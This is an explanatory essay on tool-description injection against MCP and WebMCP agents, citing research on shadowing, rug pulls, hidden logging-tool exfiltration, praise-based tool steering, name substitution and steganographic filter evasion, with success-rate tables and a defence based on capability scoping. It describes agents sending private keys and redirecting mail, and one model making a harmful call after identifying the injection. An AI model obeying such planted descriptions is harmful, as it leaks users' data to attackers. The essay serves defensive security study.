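# Tool-description injection and capability scoping: what containment can and cannot prevent when a model reads attacker-controlled text

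## How an agent reads tool descriptions, and where a defence can stand

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that carries out the requests the model writes, such as to open a file or send a message. Each kind of action the agent can take is called a tool. The model chooses among its tools by reading tool descriptions, each of which contains the tool's name, text explaining what it does and a parameter schema specifying how to call it. People with no connection to the user write many of these descriptions, and their words enter the same stream of text as the user's instructions.

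Tool-description injection exploits this arrangement. An attacker publishes a tool, or takes one over, and adds text to its description that is meant to make the model act against its user. Such a description is called poisoned, and security researchers often call the attack tool poisoning. Some defenders filter descriptions before the model reads them, or train the model to disregard instructions that do not come from its user. Capability scoping instead assumes that the attacker already controls what the model proposes. It gives the agent only the permissions its task needs and refuses every call they do not cover.

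### The agent loop

The program around the model is called the host, or harness. It assembles the text the model receives, known as the context, and carries out the model's tool calls. Suppose a host runs an assistant with four tools, which let it read its user's mail, send mail, read files and convert units. A stranger wrote the unit converter. The user asks the assistant to convert the quantities in notes.txt and mail the result to Ana.

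The host first places the four tool descriptions in the context, then adds the request and queries the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and agents generally follow the same pattern. Each query ends in either a final reply to the user or a request for a tool call. Here the model would probably first propose reading notes.txt. That proposal is only structured text with a tool's name and arguments, and the file stays unopened until the host acts. The host reads the file, appends its contents to the context and queries the model again. The model then proposes a call to the converter, the host makes the call and appends the result, and the model proposes an email to Ana. Once the host has sent the email, the model writes a closing message and the loop stops.

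A model in this role is called the planner because it chooses the next tool and its arguments. An agent might make hundreds of calls in a single turn, as Bolin points out, and the model reads the context again before each one.

### What a tool description contains

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the common standard for connecting AI applications to other people's tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview distinguishes three participants. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's own machine or over the network. The host creates a client for each server to maintain the connection. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool descriptions. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the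 model. When the model proposes a call, the host intercepts it, forwards it to the right server as a `tools/call` request, and puts the result into the conversation.

An honest description of the converter, in the format that MCP prescribes, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_units",
  "description": "Convert an amount from one unit to another.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
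    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "from": { "type": "string", "description": "Present unit, e.g. oz" },
      "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Desired unit, e.g. g" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "from", "to"]
  }
}
```

The schema lets software check that a call has the right form, for example that the amount is a number, but the explanatory text has no fixed form to check. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a tool's name have at most 128 characters, drawn from a small set, but sets no comparable limit on the description. Individual parameters can also carry descriptions, so a server's author can write prose for the model in several places.

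Much of the text in a tool description is legitimate advice on how the model should behave. In its documentation, Anthropic asks developers to explain what a tool does, when the model should use it and what each parameter means. "Use this tool before answering any question about weights" could be sound guidance from a developer or the start of an attack. Descriptions would be useless if the model never let them influence its actions, so a filter or training method has to distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones, which is harder than separating instructions from facts.

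MCP also lets a server attach annotations to a tool, such as a hint that the tool only reads data. These annotations are only as reliable as the server's author. A March post on annotations from the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) notes that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It leaves the choice of trusted servers to the host and its user, and the MCP documentation acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

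Agents have a great many tool authors to trust. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main development kits. Downloads indicate how widely developers have adopted the standard, but they are a poor measure of how many people use agents.

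### Prompt injection through a description

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions placed in text it was only meant to use as information. It works because the user's request, file contents and a stranger's tool description all reach the model as text in one context. The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classes tool poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's words arrive in material the host fetches rather than in what the user types.

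Web pages and emails usually reach the model as the output of a tool. A tool description differs from an output first in its timing. An output exists only after the host has made a call, so an attacker who controls a web page must wait for the agent to open it. A description is normally in the context before the model has proposed anything. The security firm Trail of Bits called the consequence "line jumping". In *Jumping the line*, its researchers wrote a description that asked the model to add a harmful prefix to shell commands. The applications they tested, including Claude Desktop, complied when using other tools, so a user could have refused every call to the poisoned tool and still suffered the damage. Later models may respond differently to that text, but descriptions still usually enter the context before any call is made.

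Tool descriptions also appear near the start of the model's context. When a developer supplies tools, Anthropic's programming interface puts their definitions in the system prompt, the opening block of instructions to the model, above the developer's own instructions. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server puts them among the first three items of the prompt, ahead of the user's messages. Neither company's documentation establishes that this position makes a model more likely to follow a description. But it does place a stranger's text beside the operator's instructions, whereas a tool's output comes later, in the conversation history.

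Tool descriptions also persist across steps. Codex sends the model the whole context at every step, and each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, so the provider can reuse its computation on the unchanged part. A description present at the first step is therefore present at every later step, including those where the model is choosing a different tool. A tool's output stays in the conversation too, but it can affect only the choices made after it arrives.

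The separation between servers offers little protection here. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the connections apart but combines the descriptions from all of them for a single model, so the author of one description can try to influence calls to another server without any channel between the two.

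Some hosts depart from this pattern and load descriptions on demand, mainly to save tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). A typical set of five servers can use about 55,000 tokens on definitions before any work begins, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*. With tool search, the model starts with a search function and perhaps a few common tools, and the host adds the full description of another tool only when a search finds it. Anthropic has made this the default in its kit for building agents, with some exceptions. A poisoned description deferred this way enters the context in full only if a search retrieves it. It then arrives before any call to its tool and remains available in later turns until the host condenses that part of the conversation. Because the search matches words in the descriptions, an attacker has some influence over which searches will find the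 tool.

A tool's description can also change after installation. A server can change its tools during a conversation and notify the host, which then typically requests the new list, so the description now in the context may not be the one the user read. The specification does not require clients to inspect descriptions for suspicious content before passing them on. Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients and found that five performed no such inspection, which is known as static validation.

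In the example, the stranger has poisoned the converter's description. The user doesn't know this and has asked the assistant only for the conversion and the mail to Ana.

### Where a defence can stand

For an attack of this kind to do harm through a tool, the attacker's text has to reach the model, the model has to propose the harmful call, and the host has to execute it. For one attempt, the probability of harm is therefore a product of three factors:

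P(harm) = P(text reaches the model) × P(model proposes the harmful call, given the text) × P(call executes, given the proposal)

Filtering lowers the first factor: the host removes or rewrites a poisoned description, which keeps the attacker's words out of the context. Training lowers the second by making the model less likely to comply with those words if it reads them. Scoping lowers the third, and can reduce it to zero for calls outside the agent's permissions.

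To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without any defence the text always reaches the model, the model complies half the time, and the host executes whatever the model proposes. The probability of harm is then 1 × 0.5 × 1, or 50 percent. A filter that stops four in five poisoned descriptions, combined with training that cuts compliance with the rest to one in ten, lowers it to 0.2 × 0.1 × 1, or 2 percent per attempt. But an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts still succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If the harmful call lies outside the agent's permissions and the host refuses all such calls, the third factor is zero, so the probability of harm is zero however many attempts the attacker makes.

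The first two factors also depend on each other more than the multiplication suggests, because the second has to describe the texts that get past the filter. If the filter mostly catches crude attacks that the model would have ignored anyway, the attacks that get through will be the more persuasive ones, and the second factor rises as the first falls. Two defences that look strong in separate tests can therefore add little to each other. Attackers can also revise a description until it passes the filter and the model complies, so a measured compliance rate applies only to the attacks tested, and later attacks may exceed it.

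A permission check can avoid this difficulty because it need not interpret the attacker's prose. If a rule allows mail only to Ana, the host can compare the address in the proposed call with the address in the rule, and the result is the same however persuasive the description was. Surapani and colleagues accordingly treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, and they place the decision about what an agent may do at the moment of the tool call. The Model Context Protocol maintainers similarly advise developers to keep their actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls.

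Human approval also reduces the third factor, though seldom to zero. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Trail of Bits objected that many coding applications let users turn on automatic execution, and that people tend to consult an assistant on matters they are poorly equipped to check. The approval dialog may also make review harder. Huang and colleagues found that users of Claude Desktop and Cline had to scroll sideways to see the full values of the parameters they were approving.

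The third factor is zero only for calls outside the task's permissions, and only if the host checks every call. A harmful call that the permissions allow is as likely to execute as before, so in the invented case its probability stays at 2 percent. The formula also leaves out harm that needs no tool call, such as a false statement in the assistant's reply. Existing products do not always check every call. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the sandbox that restricts file and network access applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

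## How a poisoned tool description steers an agent

The stranger who wrote the unit converter can do harm even if the assistant never converts anything, because the model also reads the converter's description when it chooses the mail tool. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, express this as a formula. At step t, the planner draws the next action a from a probability distribution π:

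a_t ~ π(m_t, {d})

Here m_t is the agent's state, meaning the conversation so far, including all earlier actions and tool outputs, and {d} is the set of visible tool descriptions. If the action is a tool call, it includes the arguments.

Under the formula, the converter's description can affect any of the assistant's actions, not only calls to the converter. The assistant in the example has four descriptions in {d}, and the probability that it mails Ana depends on all four. Even an honest description has some effect of this kind, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so text that makes a call to the converter more likely makes the other actions, taken together, less likely. A poisoned description can also change the arguments the model writes for a different tool.

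In this model of the attack, the attacker changes the tool's description but not its code, so a test of the converter's arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The attack succeeds if the agent takes the attacker's chosen action when it would not have done so under the original descriptions. The attack can take more than one step, since one call can read a password file into the agent's state and a later call can send it out.

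### What attackers put in descriptions

Tool poisoning got its name from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer published on 1 April 2025. They wrote a tool that took two numbers to add and a free-text parameter, and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. In the tool's description, they claimed that it would fail unless the model first read certain files and copied their contents into the text parameter. One file held credentials for the user's other servers, and another was a private key for logging in to remote machines. Cursor's agent read both and passed them to the tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments and hid the key completely. A schema check would not have helped, because the stolen text was a valid value for a text parameter.

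In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server as well as the malicious one. The adding tool's description contained a false technical reason for sending all email to the attacker's address. The agent sent email there even when the user had named another recipient. This is called shadowing, and it works without any call to the poisoned tool. In the running example, the converter's description could redirect the mail meant for Ana, and a log of the session would list only the trusted mail tool, with the wrong address appearing only in the arguments.

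Attackers can also leave the user's task intact and add a step to it. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied descriptions that make the agent call an attacker's logging tool after the last legitimate call. The user still gets the right answer, but the agent also sends the logging tool the user's request, the name of the server it used, that server's response and its own reply.

A description can steer an agent without containing an instruction. If the converter's code is malicious, the attacker only needs the model to choose it over competing tools, since every call gives it some of the user's data. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical competitor after its description gained one sentence calling it the most effective for its purpose and urging its use.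 An automated attack, *ToolTweak* (2025), raised a tool's selection rate from about 20 percent to as much as 81 percent by repeatedly editing its name and description.

Plain praise has a similar effect. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, pairs of tools in which one description included praise with no checkable claims. Four kinds of praise together raised the praised tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. Sometimes the praised tool could not do the job, for example because it accepted files of at most 5 MB and the task involved 300 MB. Across four applications with such numeric limits, praise raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano chose the inadequate tool from 16 to 51 percent. But neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Shi and colleagues point out that honest vendors also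 write descriptions to get their tools chosen. A defence that looks for malicious instructions will find none in this kind of text.

Parameter names affect the choice too. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five models sets of tools that did the same job and differed in a single metadata field. When one of two email tools called its recipient parameter `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose it only 1 to 10 percent of the time. When the parameter was called `receiver`, they chose that tool 35 to 51 percent of the time, close to an even split. When the models chose among three tools, the median effect of a schema change was 3.82 in log-odds, counting only effects distinguishable from zero. This is equivalent to odds of about 46 to 1 between two otherwise identical tools. For server names, the median was 1.48, or about 4 to 1.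 These edits were harmless, but an attacker could use the same preferences to get a malicious tool called more often.

Instructions placed in names and parameters have had less consistent results. Hu and colleagues tested a short instruction to use the logging tool in four places separately: a tool's name, a parameter's name, a parameter's default value and the description. The description worked best with GPT-4o on 160 requests about GitHub. Names and defaults have to look like code, which leaves little room for a condition or a reason. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) put persuasive text in the descriptions of individual parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the malicious tool every time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Lee, Chang and colleagues also falsely marked a malicious tool as read-only. This succeeded in 87 percent of runs in one test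 and 6 percent in another that covered more tasks, so the effect of the mark depends on its context.

An attacker's server can also offer a harmless description until the user approves the tool, then replace it with a malicious one, which Invariant Labs called a rug pull. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined the code of eleven frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build hosts, and found that none compared a tool's new description with the previous one. These frameworks request the tool list at most once per session, so a changed description would reach the model at the start of the next session without any warning to the user. The maintainers of the MCP development kit rejected the researchers' report of the problem, replying that hosts were responsible for protecting against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls.

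### Success rates and why they differ

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's intended action. Researchers differ in what evidence of this they accept and in which tools they poison. The largest benchmark from 2025 is *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Models | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Success rate |
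|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 model settings, 2025 or earlier | One tool added to a real server's list | The model proposes the harmful action through a legitimate tool | 36.5% on average, 72.8% at most |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-OSS-120B | One description and a logging tool | The agent calls the logging tool right after the last legitimate call | 62.64% to 100% across 18 pairs of model and server |
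| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini for the rate given here | About 40% of the descriptions, all of little-used tools | The attacker's action enters the agent's sequence of actions | 10.31% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 models, July 2026 | One malicious server | The agent makes a call that serves the attack, or contacts the attacker's address | 22.9% overall, 0.4% to 49.7% by model |

In *MCPTox*, Wang and colleagues built 1,348 test cases from 353 real tools on 45 working MCP servers. Each case pairs a harmless request with a poisoned tool written to respond to it. Descriptions that altered an argument of a call the user wanted succeeded most often, in 46.7 percent of cases on average. Decoys that resembled a useful tool but directed the model to a different action succeeded in 36.7 percent, and false rules attached to a routine operation succeeded in 26.7 percent. Even the most cautious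 model refused in fewer than 3 percent of cases. The highest success rate for any model was 72.8 percent, against o1-mini, which is now an old model. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen3 models raised the average success rate against them by 27.8 points, which suggests that their greater ability to follow instructions helped the attack.

These rates depend heavily on how the attacker writes the description. Wang and colleagues moved malicious instructions into tool descriptions from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through tool outputs. With Qwen3-8B, these instructions succeeded 0.1 percent of the time or less, compared with 14 percent for the team's own descriptions, or 41.8 percent with reasoning on. A tool's output is the newest text in the context when the model reads it, so a bare command there can take effect at once. A description stays the same at every step, so a command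 in it needs a condition that tells the model when to act.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues with GPT-4o supports this explanation. A bare instruction to use the logging tool succeeded in at most 12.4 percent of runs. Their full template added an instruction on when to use the tool, an official-sounding reason and a statement that the step was compulsory. The best wording of this template succeeded in 66.8 percent of runs, compared with 34.3 percent for the best wording that left out when to use the tool. These figures are rough because they generated only three wordings for each variant, but the gap is large.

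The main *Log-To-Leak* experiment tested four models on 555 requests to five servers: GitHub, Mapbox, PayPal, Yahoo Finance and the browser tool Playwright. Of the 20 model-server pairs, Hu and colleagues left out two because GPT-5 never produced a valid tool call on those servers. In 16 of the remaining 18, the share of tasks completed changed by at most 6.63 percentage points under attack. In the other two, GPT-5's completion rate fell by 21.50 points on GitHub and 18.38 points on Mapbox. A user who judges an agent by whether it finishes the job would therefore usually not notice the attack. The evidence for this is weaker on Yahoo Finance and Playwright, where the agents completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks even without an attack. When the agent called the logging tool, between 76.55 and 95.64 percent of the fields it sent were accurate, depending on the pair.

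Shi and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, office work, travel and the messaging service Slack. They poisoned rarely used tools to try to make the agent call sensitive ones, for example to send money to the attacker. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 10 of the 97 tasks (10.31 percent). In a harsher test, they poisoned the four most used tools and added a decoy with a name similar to that of the tool they wanted the agent to call. The attack then succeeded in 19 tasks (19.59 percent).

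Attacks on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded 61.8 percent of the time in *MCPTox*. Most of this difference probably comes from how often the attack had a chance to work. The *MCPTox* requests were written to trigger the poisoned description. In AgentDojo, the tasks existed before the attack, and the added text typically called for the harmful action before any use of the poisoned tool. By design, the agent seldom needed that tool. This would also explain why poisoning popular tools nearly doubled the rate. GPT-4o-mini was one of the more resistant models in these AgentDojo tests, so its 10.31 percent rate is not typical of them.

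An attacker who can revise the text does better. Shi and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrites an attack in response to the model's behaviour, which raised the first figure from 10.31 to 15.45 percent. Shaikh and Montaruli report that the automated attack *MCP-ITP* (2026) reached a success rate of 84.2 percent using descriptions of tools that the agent never called.

The most recent of these measurements suggests that the choice of model now matters more than the choice of framework. Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 configurations, eleven using frameworks and one connecting directly to OpenAI's API. Nine of the twelve had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. The other three differed for mechanical reasons. Pydantic AI, for instance, had a lower rate because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked some scenarios before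 they reached the model. Rates varied far more across models. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 465 scored trials (0.4 percent) on Claude Fable 5, 1.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4 percent on GPT-5.5 and 49.7 percent on Amazon Nova Pro. Mistral Large 3 had twice the rate of Mistral Large 2, so newer models were not always safer.

The researchers define success broadly. Of the 2,113 successful attacks, 255 sent the secret to the researchers' server. About half of the successful attacks were calls to a tool on the malicious server that recorded the call but could not send data onward. In a real attack that tool could have sent the data on, so these cases still count as failures of the agent, but they don't all represent a stolen secret.

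The low rates for the newest Claude models also need qualifying. All 45 scenarios derive from published techniques, and the models may have seen similar attacks in training, so a description written for a particular model could succeed more often. Shaikh and Montaruli's rate for Claude Fable 5 also excludes dozens of trials that the provider's content filter stopped before the model produced any output. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only 10 trials, but in 4 of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. The tests ran from 22 to 24 July 2026, so they include no model released that autumn.

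Differences in what the models were asked to do may explain some of the remaining gap between studies. Claude Sonnet 4 made the extra logging call in at least 96 percent of runs on every server that Hu and colleagues tested. It is older than the models that did best in July, but calling a logging tool "for compliance" also looks much more like ordinary office procedure than sending a file of passwords to an unknown address. A model's refusal to send the passwords is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to make the logging call.

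### Tools supplied by websites

Users generally have to install or connect to an MCP server. WebMCP, a newer protocol, lets a website offer tools directly to an AI agent in the browser, such as a tool for picking dates on a booking page. An agent can therefore receive tool descriptions from a stranger just by opening a page. Developers have been able to try WebMCP on live sites since Chrome 149, through a public test described in the Chrome for Developers (2026) overview.

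In security guidance published in June, Google's Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that the names, parameters and descriptions of a site's tools may contain malicious instructions. It separately warns of instructions in what the tools return, since an honest site may pass on a hostile user's comment. These attacks are more dangerous because browser agents can act within sessions where the user is already logged in. According to the guidance, no one can guarantee safety inside the model, because language models are probabilistic. The risk was known early in the protocol's development, when Huang (2025) listed attacks through descriptions first among the injection routes in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a Microsoft presentation.

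An attacker who doesn't own a site can still add a malicious tool to it by controlling a script that the page loads from an advertiser or other outside company, as many pages do. Lee and colleagues tested this attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash using four tasks, including an online purchase and a driver update. When the description presented the malicious tool as a required step, the agents called it and sent it task data in 59 percent of runs on average. They still completed 81 percent of the tasks. The attack succeeded in 82 percent of runs if the tool appeared before any sensitive data had entered the context, but in 28 percent if it appeared just before the final action. The agents never called an added tool with a neutral name and description.

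The script could also register a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name before the site registered its own. All three models then called the malicious tool every time, as did the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This attack needs no persuasion, because a model that picks the correct name still gets the malicious tool. The persuasive description had worked on the two older models in 74 percent of runs. Better models may therefore be harder to persuade but just as vulnerable to substitution, which depends on how the browser decides who may use a name. The experiments used a software stand-in for WebMCP, so Chrome's own implementation may behave differently.

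## Can a model be made to ignore instructions in text it must read?

If tool descriptions had no effect on a model, the distribution π in Shi and colleagues' formula would be the same whatever descriptions the model could see. The model would treat an unfamiliar tool called `run_7` the same way whether its description said it converts ounces to grams or erases a disk. It could still use tools it had met in training, such as a standard command line, but it could not learn from a description what a new tool does. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) make the same point about a model's internals: if its decisions gave no weight to untrusted text, that text could not affect its output, and the model would be useless.

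An agent that uses other people's tools therefore can't be immune to their descriptions, but a developer could train the model to let a description affect only whether and how it calls the tool described. That would stop the converter's description from redirecting the mail to Ana. It would also make the model ignore useful advice, because honest descriptions often mention other tools. For example, the author of a calendar tool might tell the model to look up an address with the contacts tool first. And the rule would not have stopped Invariant Labs' first attack, in which the attacker used a tool's description to request a private key as an argument to that same tool. The model still has to judge each piece of advice by its content, and the practical question is how reliably it can do so.

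### The comparison with SQL injection

Security researchers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that programmers have learned to prevent. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Suppose a shop's website builds a query by pasting whatever name a visitor types between two quotation marks:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ana'
```

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true. The database then returns every customer's orders.

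Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the database `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`, and the database works out the structure of the query before it receives the visitor's text. It then treats that text purely as a value, so the same trick only makes it search for a customer with that text as their name. The database never has to recognise the attack. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, conclude from this and similar cases, such as script injection in web pages, that separating code from data worked, while trying to detect malicious input did not.

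The fix for SQL injection depends on SQL having a grammar that separates code from data, which English lacks. Hosts put tool descriptions in a structured format, but the format only marks where each description begins and ends, and the model reads everything in between as language.

Tool descriptions also differ from database values because they are supposed to change the model's plan. A database can stop a customer's name from changing the structure of a query without losing anything, since a name never needs to do that. But a model has to use tool descriptions when it plans, so even if it knew exactly which words came from an untrusted source, it would still have to decide which of them to act on.

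### What the inseparability theorem proves

Pant and colleagues' theorem, published in June 2026, concerns models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same way. A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is the same whoever wrote the token. The model's layers then mix in information from the surrounding text, producing the internal representations that the model uses to compute its next action. Suppose an observer sees one of these representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted text.

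How often the observer must be wrong depends on how much the two kinds of representation overlap. Let P(z) be the probability of representation z when the text is trusted, and Q(z) its probability when the text is untrusted. The total variation distance between the two distributions, TV, is half the sum of |P(z) − Q(z)| over all z. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The best possible observer always names the source that makes z more probable, and is wrong whenever z came from the other one. If the two sources are equally common, the probability of error is

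½ Σ min(P(z), Q(z)) = ½(1 − TV)

With TV = 0.99, the distributions are almost completely separate, and the observer's error is ½ × 0.01 = 0.005, or one case in 200. The error is zero only when TV = 1.

Pant and colleagues then connect this error to the model's behaviour. They define semantic-faithful control as the requirement that two untrusted texts with the same meaning have the same effect on sensitive decisions, such as whether to call a tool. Because the model attends to untrusted text, that text enters the computation behind those decisions, and the model has to learn which differences in wording to disregard. It learns this from a finite set of examples, but the same message has endlessly many forms, including paraphrases, translations, coded versions and versions with meaningless characters added at the end. Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore cannot guarantee correct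 behaviour on the rest. They conclude that no mechanism working entirely within the shared representation can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

The last step of the argument does not follow. Even if training does not certify the model's behaviour on some new wording, the model may still handle that wording correctly. A model that refused every tool call would be useless, but it would satisfy the property while processing all text in the same way, so shared processing alone does not force a violation. Pant and colleagues cite better evidence that violations occur in practice: earlier experiments in which meaningless strings of characters made several models comply with requests they had been refusing.

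The theorem also sets no minimum for the error. With TV = 0.999999, the observer would be wrong once in two million cases, which many users would accept. But the formula gives an average over whatever text arrives, and an attacker can choose text from the region where the distributions overlap. Pant and colleagues extend the formula to an attacker who makes TV as small as possible. They expect the error to approach 50 percent as the attacker's resources grow, but say they have not proved this.

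Even the overlap is partly an assumption. It certainly exists for raw embeddings, since trusted and untrusted texts share words. Between 61.5 and 82.3 percent of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in a collection of user messages, depending on the tokenizer. But an agent acts on representations from later layers, which also reflect a word's position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap too. In support, they report that a statistical measure of the distance between the two kinds of text in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at the ninth, then fell to 0.76 at the last. These values do not prove overlap, because the measure can be well below its maximum for distributions that are close together but do not overlap. The texts also differed in subject and style, so the measurement does not isolate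 the effect of who wrote them.

The property also differs from what a user of tools needs. It requires a model to behave the same way on texts with the same meaning, but it allows that meaning to influence the model. Suppose the converter's description falsely states that the mail server rejects converted quantities unless the message also goes to an archive address. A model that believed this lie in every paraphrase and every language would satisfy semantic-faithful control and still send the attacker the mail. A model could also violate the property without ever obeying an attacker, for instance by refusing a harmless request in one wording and accepting it in another. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish Pant and colleagues' broader conclusion that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible.

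Even if a model could identify the source of every text without error, this would solve little of the problem with tool descriptions. The host can already identify which server sent each one. Honest and malicious servers are equally untrusted when they are unfamiliar, so identifying the server doesn't show whether its description is deceptive.

The theorem explicitly excludes designs that enforce a separation. One processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders that communicate only through a restricted interface. Another stops the parts of the model that make sensitive decisions from attending to untrusted text. A third has a component outside the model decide whether to run a tool call, as capability scoping does. Pant and colleagues also exempt models that attach a permanent mark of origin to each token, and they cite ASIDE, a 2025 design that gives instructions and data different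 embeddings from the first layer on. An exempt design is not necessarily safe, because even a model with perfect marks of origin cannot use the converter without letting the converter's description influence it.

### Filters weaker than the model they protect

A host could instead use a smaller, faster program to reject malicious text before the model reads it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that some models cannot be protected this way if the filter is much faster than the model. They argue that this condition is realistic because developers could use a filter as powerful as the model in the model's place, and would then have to make the filter itself trustworthy.

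The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. In this version, the solver starts with a number and squares it t times in succession, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. No one knows how to speed this up by using many computers at once. But n is the product of two primes, and whoever chose those primes can use them to skip nearly all the squarings. The proof assumes that such puzzles are slow to solve for anyone without this shortcut.

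The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The encrypted message looks like random bits, and the attacker uses them to choose among words an innocent writer might have used. If a converter's description could equally well use "change" or "convert", the choice can carry one bit. The result reads like ordinary text and has almost the same statistics. A model built for the purpose can recover the bits, solve the puzzle, decrypt the instruction and carry it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this text from innocent text.

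Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists, but grant that it may behave in a contrived way, since it looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. Their result shows that some attacks can defeat every fast filter, but not how common such attacks are or whether they work on any model in use. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that cost more than 60 million dollars. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but it is weak evidence of how often a filter stops the attacks people actually write.

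The condition on speed is also easier to avoid with tool descriptions than with chat messages. A description usually stays the same for weeks, so a host could spend far longer checking it at installation than the model spends reading it. Ball and colleagues have stronger versions of the theorem that cover slower filters, but these require the model to hold a secret key for reading the attacker's hidden messages. They also prove a version for filters that rewrite text instead of rejecting it, which relies on hidden patterns that survive the rewriting. These results concern the worst case over all possible models, so estimating the risk from a particular model requires testing it.

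### What training has achieved

Developers train models to resist injection by giving them tasks that contain planted instructions and rewarding them for finishing without following those instructions. This changes the probability that the model complies, the second factor in the probability of harm. Late in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was among the most resistant models. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack hijacked it 4.7 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded 33.6 percent of the time, and one with a hundred attempts 63.0 percent. Rates for competing models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92 percent.

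The figures published in September 2026 are much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes for AI security and several developers. The attacks come from public competitions, and Gray Swan chose those that worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt, 0.7 percent with ten and 1.0 percent with fifteen. Most successes came in tasks where the agent operated a computer through its screen. Within fifteen attempts, the success rate was 4.1 percent for those tasks, 0.3 percent for coding and 0.0 percent for tool use.

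Fable 5.1 faced attacks written for other models. The card reports only models that the competitors had not been attacking, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. Anthropic's safety classifiers also passed 23 percent of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This seems to have made little difference to the results, as one attack in 1,653 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and four in 5,471 against Fable 5.1 itself.

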